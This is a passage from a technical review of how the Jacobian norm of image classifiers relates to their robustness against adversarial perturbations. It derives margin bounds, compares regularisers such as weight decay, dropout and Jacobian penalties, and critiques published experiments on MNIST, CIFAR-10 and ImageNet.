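and the distance D to the nearest boundary is the smallest D_c. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-largest logit. A rival 10 logits behind is at distance 1 if its gradient difference has length 10, while a rival only 4 behind is at distance 2 if its gradient difference has length 2.

Jakubovitz and Giryes use this formula to connect the distance to the Frobenius norm. Every gap is at least as large as the logit margin m, which takes care of the numerator. For the denominator,

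$$\|J_y - J_c\|_2^2 \;\le\; 2\big(\|J_y\|_2^2 + \|J_c\|_2^2\big) \;\le\; 2\,\|J\|_F^2$$

The first inequality holds for any two vectors, with equality when they are exactly opposite. The second holds because the squared Frobenius norm adds up the squared lengths of all the rows, including these two. The result is their Proposition 3:

$$D \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F}$$

With a margin of 8 and a norm of 4, the bound is 8/(√2 × 4), or about 1.41. To first order, no perturbation with an L2 length below 1.41 changes the prediction. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, changes each pixel by 0.05, or 13 grey levels.

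The true distance can be much larger than this bound. The two are equal only if the runner-up's gradient is the exact opposite of the correct class's and every other row is zero. If the ten rows are instead perpendicular and equally long, with the same margin and Frobenius norm as before, each row has a squared length of 1.6, the difference between any two has length 1.79, and the nearest boundary is at a distance of 4.47. The attacker then needs a perturbation 3.2 times as long as before. The inequality also holds with the spectral norm ‖J‖₂ in place of ‖J‖_F, because J_y − J_c is Jᵀ times a vector of length √2. In this example, the spectral-norm bound equals the true distance of 4.47.

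Part of the Jacobian describes changes that shift all the logits equally, which cannot change the prediction. Subtracting the average row from every row removes that part. For the toy Jacobian, this leaves the rows (−0.5, −2.5) and (0.5, 2.5), and the norm falls from 7.07 to 3.61. With the toy network's margin of 1, the bound rises from 0.10 to 0.196, which is the exact distance to the boundary in the linear approximation.

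Cross-Lipschitz regularisation penalises the sum of ‖J_j − J_k‖² over pairs of classes, so movement shared by all the outputs doesn't affect it. This sum equals K times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after its average row is subtracted from every row, so computing it takes only K gradients for K classes. Jakubovitz and Giryes give the K(K − 1)/2 terms in the pairwise sum as one reason to prefer their own penalty, but that penalty also needs K gradients.

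### What the bound assumes

This result assumes that the linear approximation holds all the way to the decision boundary. An exact version doesn't need this assumption, but it requires a bound on the Jacobian norm throughout a region around the image. Jakubovitz and Giryes use the mean value theorem to show that the change in the logits divided by the length of the perturbation is at most the Jacobian norm at some point between the original image and the perturbed one. So if the norm is at most L everywhere within a distance R of the image, no perturbation shorter than both R and m/(√2L) can change the prediction. Averaging the norm over held-out images does not provide such a bound.

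The bound also applies to each image separately, with that image's own margin. If every image had the same margin m, the average norm would still give a bound on the average distance. The average of 1/‖J‖_F is at least 1 divided by the average norm, so the average distance would be at least m/√2 divided by the average norm. But margins can differ, and two networks with the same norm of 4 but margins of 8 and 2 have bounds of 1.41 and 0.35.

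The bound can be used to check published figures. For an MNIST network with no defence, Jakubovitz and Giryes report an average norm of 0.14 and an average DeepFool perturbation of 20.7% of the image's length. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9.4, so the perturbation has a length of about 1.9. Under the bound, a typical margin could then be at most √2 × 0.14 × 1.9, or 0.38, which would put the probability of the correct class below 60%. A network with 99% accuracy is normally far more confident than that. Either the linear approximation fails well before the boundary, or the published norm does not measure the change in the raw logits per unit of pixel value. The second explanation seems more likely, since Hoffman and colleagues' unregularised MNIST network had a norm of 32.9.

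Jakubovitz and Giryes also argue that a small Jacobian norm limits the positive curvature of the decision boundary. Earlier work had found that positively curved boundaries make a network easier to fool with universal perturbations, single perturbations that work on many images. The argument approximates the matrix of second derivatives of each logit by J_kᵀJ_k. This approximation does not suit the ReLU networks they trained. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the logits are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, but J_kᵀJ_k is zero there only if the gradient is zero. The margin bound does not depend on this argument.

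### A lower bound reported as an upper bound

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, cite Proposition 3 as showing that the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example. The original inequality gives a lower bound on that distance, with the norm in the denominator. The example with perpendicular rows contradicts their version, since its norm is 4 and its distance is 4.47. The misreading also conflicts with their conclusion that minimising the norm improves robustness, because if the norm were an upper bound on the distance, minimising it would force adversarial examples closer.

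They use the proposition to argue that pruning, which removes weights from a network, can make it more robust. In a ReLU network, each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over the active paths from one pixel to one class, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Removing paths should therefore reduce the norm. The correction does not undermine this reasoning, but it is incomplete because the contributions can have opposite signs, so removing a path can make an entry larger.

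The direction of the inequality matters most for a network with a large norm. A norm that is small relative to the margin rules out nearby adversarial examples, to first order. A large norm does not establish that there are any. A valid upper bound needs different quantities. Let J̃ be the Jacobian with its average row removed. For at least one rival class, ‖J_y − J_c‖₂ is no smaller than ‖J̃‖_F/√(K − 1), so

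$$D \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{K-1}\,(z_y - z_{\min})}{\|\tilde J\|_F}$$

where z_min is the smallest logit. For ten classes the square root is 3. A large norm therefore implies a nearby adversarial example only when it is large compared with the whole spread of the logits, which can be much wider than the margin.

### Attacks with an L-infinity budget

To first order, the best way for an L-infinity attacker with budget b to narrow the gap between two logits is an FGSM step, which reduces the gap by b times the L1 norm of its gradient (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries). An L2 attacker with the same budget can reduce the gap by b times the gradient's L2 norm.

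Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general rule as their Lemma 2. To first order, an attack with an Lp budget of b increases the training loss by

$$b\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual. The lemma is about the gradient of the loss, but the same reasoning applies to any differentiable function, including the gap between two logits. The L-infinity distance to the boundary with class c is therefore (z_y − z_c)/‖J_y − J_c‖₁. For the toy network, this distance is 1/6, the budget at which FGSM succeeds.

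The L1 norm of a vector with d entries is at most √d times its L2 norm, so the margin bound becomes

$$D_\infty \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}\,\|J\|_F}$$

The extra factor √d is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10. With a margin of 8 and a norm of 4, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.051 per pixel (13 grey levels) on MNIST and 0.026 (6.5 grey levels) on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 64 grey levels on MNIST, about five times as large.

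The gradient's L1 norm is √d times its L2 norm only if every entry has the same size. If the entries resemble independent normal draws with mean zero, the ratio is about 0.8√d, which is 22 on MNIST and 44 on CIFAR-10. If only one entry is nonzero, the two norms are equal. In principle, two MNIST networks with gradients of equal L2 norm can therefore differ by up to a factor of 28 in their sensitivity to L-infinity attacks, a much wider range than the factor of 3.2 between the Frobenius and spectral norms. In practice the range may be narrow, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the L1 and L2 norms of the loss gradient were almost proportional across their CIFAR-10 networks.

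Dual norms also explain why noise is much less harmful than an attack. An attacker chooses the signs of the pixel changes so that their effects on the gap add up, whereas with random signs the effects mostly cancel. For an MNIST image with a gap of 8 and a gradient difference of length 5.66, the shortest successful L2 attack has length 1.41. Gaussian noise of the same length has a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel, and the resulting change in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.29. The gap is 28 times as large as that, so the noise almost never changes the prediction.

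This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST network withstood noise but not smaller adversarial perturbations. It also shows how an average-case measure can help predict vulnerability to attacks. Accuracy under noise is a poor predictor, because it stays near its clean value until the noise is much larger than the smallest successful attack. The distance that noise moves the logits is a better one, because dividing it by σ gives the Frobenius norm, which together with the margin bounds the size of that attack.

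Comparing Jacobian norms across image sizes is misleading because of the factor √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, in ReLU networks with standard random initial weights, the typical L2 length of each logit's gradient does not depend on the number of pixels. But the L2 length of a fixed change to every pixel grows as √d. An untrained network for larger images therefore has about the same Jacobian norm as one for smaller images but is more vulnerable to changes of the same size per pixel.

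### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

The worst-case response to a general Lp budget, with the change in the logits measured in an Lq norm, is an operator norm:

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1}\|Jv\|_q$$

The (2, 2) norm is the spectral norm. The (∞, ∞) norm is the largest L1 norm of any class's gradient, and the (1, 2) norm is the largest distance a unit change in a single pixel can move the logits. The Frobenius norm is not an operator norm of this kind.

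*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that a version of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the Jacobian's operator norm ‖J‖_{p,q} at each training image. A ReLU network is exactly linear in any region where the same units stay active. If b is small enough that every perturbation with Lp norm at most b stays inside the image's region, the largest Lq change an attacker can make to the logits is exactly b‖J‖_{p,q}. Training the network to keep that change small therefore penalises the operator norm.

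The theorem also covers the algorithm that finds the perturbation. The power method finds a matrix's largest singular value by multiplying a vector alternately by the matrix and its transpose. PGD does the same with the Jacobian J, since the forward pass gives the effect of J on the current perturbation and the backward pass multiplies by Jᵀ. The two procedures become identical in the limit of infinitely large PGD steps, if each step is followed by a projection back to the perturbation budget.

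The equivalence holds when p and q are 1, 2 or infinity and the attack maximises the Lq distance between the clean and perturbed logits. Ordinary adversarial training maximises the cross-entropy loss instead, so it meets these conditions only approximately. Its perturbation budget also usually extends beyond a single linear region, but Roth and colleagues argue that the correspondence remains close as long as the Jacobian is nearly constant.

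Their experiments support the link for the Jacobian's spectral norm. On CIFAR-10, they trained a seven-layer convolutional network with a penalty on this norm at each training image, and chose the penalty's strength to match the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network. The two networks were equally robust to ten-step PGD. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms bounds the Jacobian's spectral norm at every input, but penalizing those matrix norms barely improved on ordinary training. The Jacobian's norm near the data therefore seems to matter much more than a bound that holds everywhere.

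Roth and colleagues expect a Frobenius penalty to protect less well than a spectral one against L2 attacks. They argue that the strongest perturbation follows the direction of the largest singular value, and that the Frobenius norm is only an upper bound on that value. But they describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, which is the nuclear norm. With ten equal singular values, the nuclear norm is ten times the spectral norm, while the Frobenius norm is only about 3.2 times it. The derivative of ½‖J‖²_F with respect to a singular value is that value, so the Frobenius penalty pushes hardest on the largest one, while a nuclear penalty pushes equally on all of them. The Frobenius penalty is thus closer to a spectral penalty than their description suggests. They did not train with a Frobenius penalty, so they did not test their prediction.

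The spectral norm is also an imperfect measure of what an attacker can do. In the toy network, the input direction that moves the logits furthest lowers the margin by 4.24 per unit of length, while the best direction for an attacker lowers it by 5.10. The attacker cares only about the difference between two logits, but the spectral norm also counts movement that both logits share.

### Four penalties compared

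Tsyganov and colleagues directly compared penalties on four norms of the logit Jacobian: Frobenius, spectral, infinity, and the two-to-infinity norm that they propose. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, penalizing the square of one norm at a time. The table gives the accuracy on TinyImageNet under PGD attack, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
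|---|---|
| None | 20.2 ± 0.1 |
| Frobenius | 20.7 ± 0.5 |
| Spectral | 20.0 ± 0.5 |
| Infinity | 19.7 ± 1.0 |
| Two-to-infinity | 23.4 ± 0.7 |

The Frobenius penalty did slightly better than the spectral one, contrary to the prediction, but the difference is too small to rank them. On CIFAR-100, the Frobenius penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 11.7% to 13.3%, and the two-to-infinity penalty raised it to 14.5%. But accuracy under FGSM fell from 24.4% without a penalty to 23.5% with the Frobenius penalty and 23.3% with the spectral one.

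This is weak evidence about robustness, because the PGD attack took only two steps and a longer attack would probably have lowered all the figures. It is also hard to reconcile with the success of the spectral penalty in Roth and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the penalties were too weak to change the network much. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was between 75.7% and 75.8% with the Frobenius, spectral and infinity penalties, and 75.5% without a penalty. The stable ranks on TinyImageNet also suggest this. A penalty that selectively reduced the largest singular value would raise the stable rank, but the stable rank was 28.2 with the spectral penalty, close to the 27.8 with the Frobenius penalty.

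First-order theory does not explain why the two-to-infinity penalty did best. Tsyganov and colleagues write the Jacobian with one row per pixel, so their norm is the (1, 2) operator norm of the map from pixels to logits. By the theorem of Roth and colleagues, penalising this norm corresponds to training against attacks with an L1 budget, which can put the whole change in one pixel, but PGD in its usual form changes all the pixels at once. Tsyganov and colleagues expected their norm to do well because it gives finer control over individual rows when a matrix has many more rows than columns, but they do not derive a robustness guarantee from this intuition.

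### When a large norm does imply vulnerability

The margin bound does not establish whether a large norm makes a network vulnerable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that it does for untrained convolutional networks with random Gaussian weights and a single output, whose sign determines which of two classes the network predicts. For any fixed input whose entries are at most 1 in size, with a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step flips the sign, and the length of that step does not grow with the size of the image. An image with d entries of typical size 1 has length √d, so the perturbation is about 1/√d of the image's length.

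The outline of the proof is a version of the margin argument that also proves the linear approximation good enough. With high probability, three things hold:

1. The output is at most some constant a in size.
2. Its gradient at the input has a length of at least C.
3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

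The second step of the proof uses the Frobenius norm. Let J now be the Jacobian of the convolutional layers alone, which turn the image into N features, and let u be the vector of final weights that combines the features into the output. The proof shows that ‖J‖²_F is at least a constant times N. The gradient of the output is Jᵀu, and the entries of u are independent with variance 1/N, so the gradient's expected squared length is ‖J‖²_F/N. A large Frobenius norm makes a long gradient likely because a random u is unlikely to be nearly orthogonal to all the directions in which the features are sensitive to the image. Training could produce a u that is nearly orthogonal to them, and the gradient could then be short even with the same Frobenius norm.

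The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how fast the layers widen, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It establishes how the vulnerability of random networks scales with image size, but its constants are too loose to give a useful estimate of the fooling distance for an actual image. Even in the favourable case of one convolutional layer with linear activation, the proof guarantees a gradient length of only about 0.0014. At that rate, changing the output by 1 would take a perturbation of length 700, while a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 55.

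## The norm and robustness across regularisers on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Much of the evidence that networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tend to be more robust comes from Hoffman and colleagues. They trained two networks with several regularisers, measured the norm of each version on test images, and attacked networks with the same architectures. But the versions they measured and the versions they attacked were mostly different. Their experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that penalising the norm during training improves robustness than that the norm predicts how robust a trained network is.

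### Five versions of two networks

The MNIST network was a modernised LeNet, a small convolutional design from the 1990s. It had two convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and hyperbolic tangent units. The CIFAR-10 network, DDNet, had four convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and ReLU units. Hoffman and colleagues trained five versions of each network: with no regulariser, with weight decay at a strength of 0.0005, with dropout of half the units in the hidden fully connected layers, with the Jacobian penalty at λ = 0.01, and with all three together. The learning rate fell tenfold after every 50,000 steps. The table gives test-set means and 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

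| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 3.3 | 76.8 ± 0.4 | 115.1 ± 1.8 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 ± 0.1 | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 29.4 ± 0.5 |
| Dropout | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 21.5 ± 2.3 | 80.7 ± 0.4 | 184.2 ± 4.8 |
| Jacobian | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 1.1 ± 0.1 | 75.4 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 0.0 |
| All three | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 0.0 | 78.6 ± 0.2 | 5.2 ± 0.0 |

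The Jacobian penalty cut the norm about thirtyfold on both datasets. It had no clear effect on accuracy on MNIST but lowered it by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the penalty strength was carried over from MNIST without retuning. Weight decay does not target the Jacobian, but it cut the norm sevenfold on MNIST and fourfold on CIFAR-10. Some of this reduction may come from a general shrinking of the logits, which would not change any prediction.

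Dropout lowered the norm by a third on MNIST, where it gave the worst accuracy of the five versions, but raised the norm by 60% on CIFAR-10, where it gave the best. Hoffman and colleagues write that the order of stability "more or less stays the same" across the two datasets, but dropout moves from more stable than no regulariser to less stable.

Taken at face value, the CIFAR-10 results imply that adding dropout to DDNet raised accuracy by four points and, at equal margins, reduced the fooling distance by more than a third. However, the dropout network may have larger logit margins, which would offset its larger derivatives. Leaving dropout on during the measurement would also inflate the norm, although the same mistake on MNIST did not stop dropout from lowering it there. Only an attack on the dropout network could show whether it is easier to fool.

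Hoffman and colleagues also tested the MNIST networks on 2,007 digits from USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, after enlarging the images to MNIST's size. Accuracy was 80.4% with no regulariser, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 81.9% with dropout, 83.3% with weight decay and 85.7% with all three. The weight-decay network was more accurate than the Jacobian-regularised one even though its norm was four times as large, and two networks with similar norms, 1.1 and 1.2, differed in accuracy by more than four points. The norm therefore did not predict how well the networks handled the change of dataset, which is not an adversarial attack but is an input shift whose effect a stability measure might be expected to predict.

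### Which networks faced an attack

Only the white-noise test compares the individual regularisers. Hoffman and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, clipped the result to the valid range, and plotted accuracy as the noise grew. As theory predicts, the Jacobian-regularised network was the most robust on MNIST, and the penalty also helped on CIFAR-10. However, the comparison favours the Jacobian penalty, because they chose λ partly for robustness to white noise on MNIST but used standard settings for weight decay and dropout.

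For the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks they used a different set of networks. The base networks had weight decay and dropout, except ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which had only weight decay. To these they added adversarial training, the Jacobian penalty or both. Of these networks, the table gives norms only for the LeNet and DDNet versions that added the Jacobian penalty alone. They published no norm for the base networks, the adversarially trained ones or any ResNet-18.

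The experiments therefore did not test the table's ranking with adversarial attacks. They do not show whether an MNIST network trained with weight decay, which has a norm of 4.6, is harder to fool than one trained with dropout, which has a norm of 21.5, or whether DDNet with dropout, which has the largest norm of all, is the easiest version to fool.

Hoffman and colleagues measured how far each attack had to alter 1,000 test images to fool each network, and plotted the share of images on which the attack succeeded within a given distance. PGD was limited to 32 grey levels on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, and the Carlini-Wagner attack used ten rounds of binary search. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty protected the network better than adversarial training did under both attacks, and combining the penalty with adversarial training improved robustness further.

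The adversarial training in this comparison was mild. It used FGSM with a budget drawn at random between 0 and 0.01, so no pixel in a training image changed by more than 2.6 grey levels, about a twelfth of PGD's limit on MNIST. A network trained against larger perturbations would have been a stronger baseline.

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty kept its advantage under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the PGD results were mixed. Adding the penalty to adversarial training did not consistently help at perturbation sizes that already caused many errors. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this may be an artefact of PGD, a simple search that overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The Jacobian penalty simplifies the loss landscape that PGD explores. If PGD finds short perturbations more easily on a smooth landscape, it will overestimate this distance less for a network trained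 with the penalty, and so understate the penalty's benefit. The Carlini-Wagner results fit this explanation, but Hoffman and colleagues did not test it separately.

### Stronger penalties and larger images

Hoffman and colleagues varied the penalty strength λ for LeNet, DDNet and ResNet-18, and tested each network against noise and against PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. A stronger penalty generally made the networks more robust but reduced clean accuracy by varying amounts. The fooling distance could typically double before accuracy fell much. This is good evidence that the penalty works, because the architecture, data and other regularisers stayed the same as λ changed. It does not show that the norm can rank the robustness of networks trained by different methods.

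They also ran a preliminary experiment on ImageNet with ResNet-18, training one network for each of four penalty strengths between 0 and 0.001. The penalty again improved resistance to PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, but it had no visible effect on resistance to white noise. This surprised them, and they suggested that the network might already resist noise well without the penalty.

Image size is another possible explanation. Random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest successful attack before it starts to flip predictions, where d is the number of input values. That factor is 388 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values and 28 for an MNIST image. Noise strong enough to cause errors on ImageNet therefore takes the image very far from where the penalty acted, and the derivatives there may be quite different. If so, accuracy under noise is an especially poor check on the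 Jacobian norm for large images. The norms of these networks have not been published, so it is also unclear how far the penalty lowered them.

### The norm beside the fooling distance

Jakubovitz and Giryes reported both the Jacobian norm and robustness for the same kinds of network. Their MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers with ReLU units. They measured fooling distance with DeepFool and divided it by the length of each image. The table shows the averages.

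| Training | Norm on clean images | Norm on DeepFool images | Fooling distance (% of image length) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 | 20.7 | 99.1 |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 | 22.4 | 99.0 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0315 | 0.055 | 34.2 | 98.4 |
| Both | 0.0301 | 0.0545 | 36.3 | 98.0 |

Both networks trained with the Jacobian penalty have much smaller norms and much longer fooling distances than the two trained without it. Ordinary and adversarial training give nearly the same norm on clean images, although the adversarially trained network's fooling distance is 8% longer. It is hard to tell whether that 8% difference is real without figures for the spread between training runs.

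The norm on perturbed images correctly ranks all four networks by robustness. But computing it requires running DeepFool, which already gives the fooling distance. The norm helps explain what adversarial training changes, but it is much less useful as a substitute for an attack.

The norm matches the ranking of the regularisers by robustness better than it matches the size of the differences between them. The Jacobian penalty made the norm 4.4 times smaller but the fooling distance only 1.7 times longer. If the network was linear out to the decision boundary and the penalty only scaled down its Jacobian, the average margin must have fallen to about 37% of its former value. Curvature could instead explain some of the gap. Assuming that robustness is inversely proportional to the norm would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of nearly three.

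The perturbed images also allow a rough check for gradient masking. A penalty that acts only at the data points could flatten the network there and leave it steep nearby. The Jacobian-regularised network's norm grew by 75% between the clean and perturbed images, compared with 34% for the undefended network. But at the perturbed images it was still less than a third of the undefended network's norm, even though DeepFool had moved the regularised network's images further. The penalty seems to have flattened the network in a region around each image.

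#### When a stronger penalty stops helping

Jakubovitz and Giryes varied λ too, and their results show a limit that Hoffman and colleagues did not report. On MNIST, the fooling distance rose from 20.7% of the image's length with no penalty to 26.3% at λ = 0.01 and 34.2% at λ = 0.1. It then slipped to 33.5% at λ = 1, while clean accuracy dropped to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 1.21% to a peak of 4.83% at λ = 2 and fell to 4.60% at λ = 5, where accuracy was 81.5% instead of the original 88.8%. (Their λ multiplies the square root of the summed squared norms, so its values do not correspond to those of Hoffman and colleagues.)

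Giving a penalty more weight cannot make it larger at the optimum, so the norm on the training images should have kept falling, to the extent that training found the optimum. Past the peak, a smaller norm therefore probably went with a slightly shorter fooling distance. A network that gives the same logits to every image has a norm of zero, but its margins carry no information about the image. As the penalty pushes a network towards this extreme, the margins eventually start to shrink faster than the derivatives. The norm therefore tracks robustness only over a limited range, even within one architecture and training method.

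#### Comparisons with other penalties

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty increased the fooling distance from 1.21% to 3.42% of the image's norm. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation reached 2.08%, a penalty on the gradient of the loss reached 1.43%, and adversarial training reached only 1.23%. Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training gave 6.03%.

The margin argument gives no reason to expect the Jacobian penalty to beat cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which ignores only changes that cannot affect a prediction. The difference in results more likely comes from the strength or exact form of the penalties. On MNIST, the training schedule also contributed. The main comparison applied the Jacobian penalty in a separate second phase of training, but used results for the other two methods from training with the penalty throughout. When all three used the second phase, the distances were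 24.0% for the loss-gradient penalty, 30.0% for cross-Lipschitz and 34.2% for the Jacobian penalty, so the Jacobian penalty still led, but by a little less.

The adversarial training was again a weak baseline, and a poor indication of what adversarial training can achieve. Jakubovitz and Giryes mixed DeepFool images into each training batch and found that adding more of them made the MNIST network less robust. The fooling distance was 23.7% with 10% perturbed images but only 18.7% with 50%, below the undefended network's 20.7%.

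The ranking of the defences depended on the attack. Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty did better than the other methods on both datasets. Jakubovitz and Giryes also used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, choosing the most influential ones in turn. Against it, the Jacobian penalty came first on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST. Their explanation for the MNIST result is that changing n pixels by an amount A gives a perturbation of L2 length √n·|A|. A defence that increases the L2 distance therefore makes large changes harder for the attacker but does less to raise the number of pixels the attacker must change. However, the same explanation should apply to CIFAR-10, where the penalty did well.

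They also tried penalising the Jacobian of earlier layers, which measures how hidden units respond to changes in the image. On MNIST, the fooling distance was 34.2% with the penalty on the logits, 28.2% one layer earlier and 23.2% two layers earlier. They suggest that the later layers, which the penalty does not restrain, can amplify changes that the earlier layers have damped. A small Jacobian norm inside a network is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a small norm at its output.

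### Networks trained to a target norm

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) controlled the norm directly in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. While training dozens of networks for other purposes, they had noticed that attack success varied greatly between networks with nearly identical training settings, and they suspected that the size of the Jacobian was responsible. To test this, they trained eight LeNets on MNIST for each of several target magnitudes, using different random seeds and a regulariser that pushed the Jacobian's magnitude towards the target. They then attacked every network with iterated FGSM and a budget of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels.

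Attack success rose clearly with the magnitude. Adam and colleagues counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so a network could not appear vulnerable merely by being inaccurate. With eight seeds, a lucky initialisation is unlikely to have produced the trend. This design is closer to a dose-response experiment than a comparison of regularisers, since the experimenters meant to change only the target magnitude.

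They controlled what they describe as the magnitude of the Jacobian for the true class. This is the length of a single row, whereas the Frobenius norm includes every row. An attacker also benefits from raising another class's logit, which the true class's gradient does not capture. Two networks with the same true-class gradient could therefore have quite different Frobenius norms and different distances to the decision boundary.

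A regulariser that holds the gradient at a target value can also change the logits, and so the margin, which the experiment did not hold fixed. The trend supports the claim that reducing the Jacobian norm makes a network harder to fool, for one architecture, one dataset and one kind of attack. It also supports using the norm to rank networks, but only in the easiest case, where the networks differ in little else. Adam and colleagues recommend measuring the magnitude as a possible confounder before crediting some other change in the training settings with a gain in robustness, which is a more modest use than replacing the attack.

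### Do larger decision regions explain the protection?

Hoffman and colleagues attributed the effect of their penalty to the size of the decision regions, the parts of the input space that the network assigns to one class. They drew two-dimensional slices through the input space around test digits. The regions looked rugged with no regulariser, smoother with weight decay, and larger with the Jacobian penalty.

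In *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation on KMNIST, which contains cursive Japanese characters, and FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Both datasets have the same format as MNIST. They trained LeNets with penalties on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, its spectral norm, or an upper bound on the spectral norm computed from the weight matrices, and compared these with LeNets trained with weight decay or no regulariser. They then tested each network against white noise, PGD, a variant of PGD that targets the softmax probabilities, and Square Attack, with the attacks limited to 32 grey levels. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they measured how far accuracy fell under each attack.

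The spectral penalty gave the best protection against both kinds of PGD on KMNIST, but every method except weight decay was the best regulariser for some combination of dataset and attack. The methods differed little under white noise, although Hoffman and colleagues had found a clear advantage for the Jacobian penalty on MNIST. One possible reason is that Johansson and colleagues chose the penalty strength with the lowest loss on clean validation images, whereas Hoffman and colleagues also considered robustness to noise.

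Johansson and colleagues measured the decision regions by sampling points on spheres of different sizes around each image and looking for the smallest sphere that contained a point of another predicted class. On FashionMNIST, the Frobenius and spectral penalties gave the largest regions. On KMNIST, all the regularisers gave regions of similar size, but their protection against attacks varied, and weight decay did badly despite its large regions. They conclude that region size does not fully explain robustness, and that selecting a network for its large regions can lead to a poor choice.

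Their measurement only partly supports such a broad conclusion. Random points on a sphere in 784 dimensions almost never lie in the direction an attacker would choose, so the sampled distance is far longer than the distance to the nearest boundary. If one network's nearest boundary is further away in L2 at every image, that network is more robust to L2 attacks by definition. The experiment does show that networks can have equal distances in random directions and still differ in vulnerability, which weakens the argument from slices through random directions. It does not directly test the Frobenius norm, because Johansson and colleagues did not publish the norms of their networks.

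### Small norms without robustness

In one published set of results, the more robust network had the larger Jacobian norms, contrary to the usual claim. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a Jacobian norm for each layer of ResNet-20, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, every norm was between 0.000 and 0.004, yet accuracy fell to 0% under PGD and 14% under FGSM. After adversarial training with a Jacobian penalty, the norms were between 0.013 and 0.782, and accuracy was 54% under PGD and 62% under FGSM.

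These are layer-wise norms, so they do not directly contradict results for the full input-output Jacobian. Liu and colleagues also describe the outputs they differentiate inconsistently, as probabilities in one place and logits in another. If they are probabilities, very confident predictions could explain the tiny values. Still, a norm of nearly zero went with no measured robustness, which is a reason to be cautious about using a reported norm as a score.

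Their complete method combines the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training and a selective penalty on input gradients. One table lists its accuracy on ResNet-20 under PGD as 57.6%, but another lists 53.7% and gives 57.6% as the FGSM figure. The lower value is probably correct. Ordinary adversarial training reached 39.1% in the same comparison. Since the method changes several things at once, the gain cannot be credited to the Jacobian penalty alone.

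### Stronger attacks

The PGD attack in that comparison took seven steps with a budget of 8 grey levels. Tsyganov and colleagues used an even weaker two-step attack to test their four Jacobian penalties. They reported each network's stable rank but not its norm, so their results cannot test the norm as a score either.

Testing with weak attacks is a particular concern for defences from this period. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many defences relied on gradient masking, which inflated their measured robustness until stronger attacks broke them. AutoAttack became a standard test in response. None of the experiments on Jacobian penalties described here used it, although Johansson and colleagues included Square Attack, its gradient-free component.

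Accuracy can be much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, even for networks that are truly robust to some degree. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a large residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training, had 51.3% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8 grey levels. Liu and colleagues report 53.7% under seven steps of PGD for a much smaller network with 90.1% accuracy on clean images. That 53.7% looks too high by comparison, and their attack probably missed many adversarial examples that AutoAttack would have found.

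AutoAttack usually reduces the accuracy of networks without adversarial training to very low levels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD for its main results because AutoAttack reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy.

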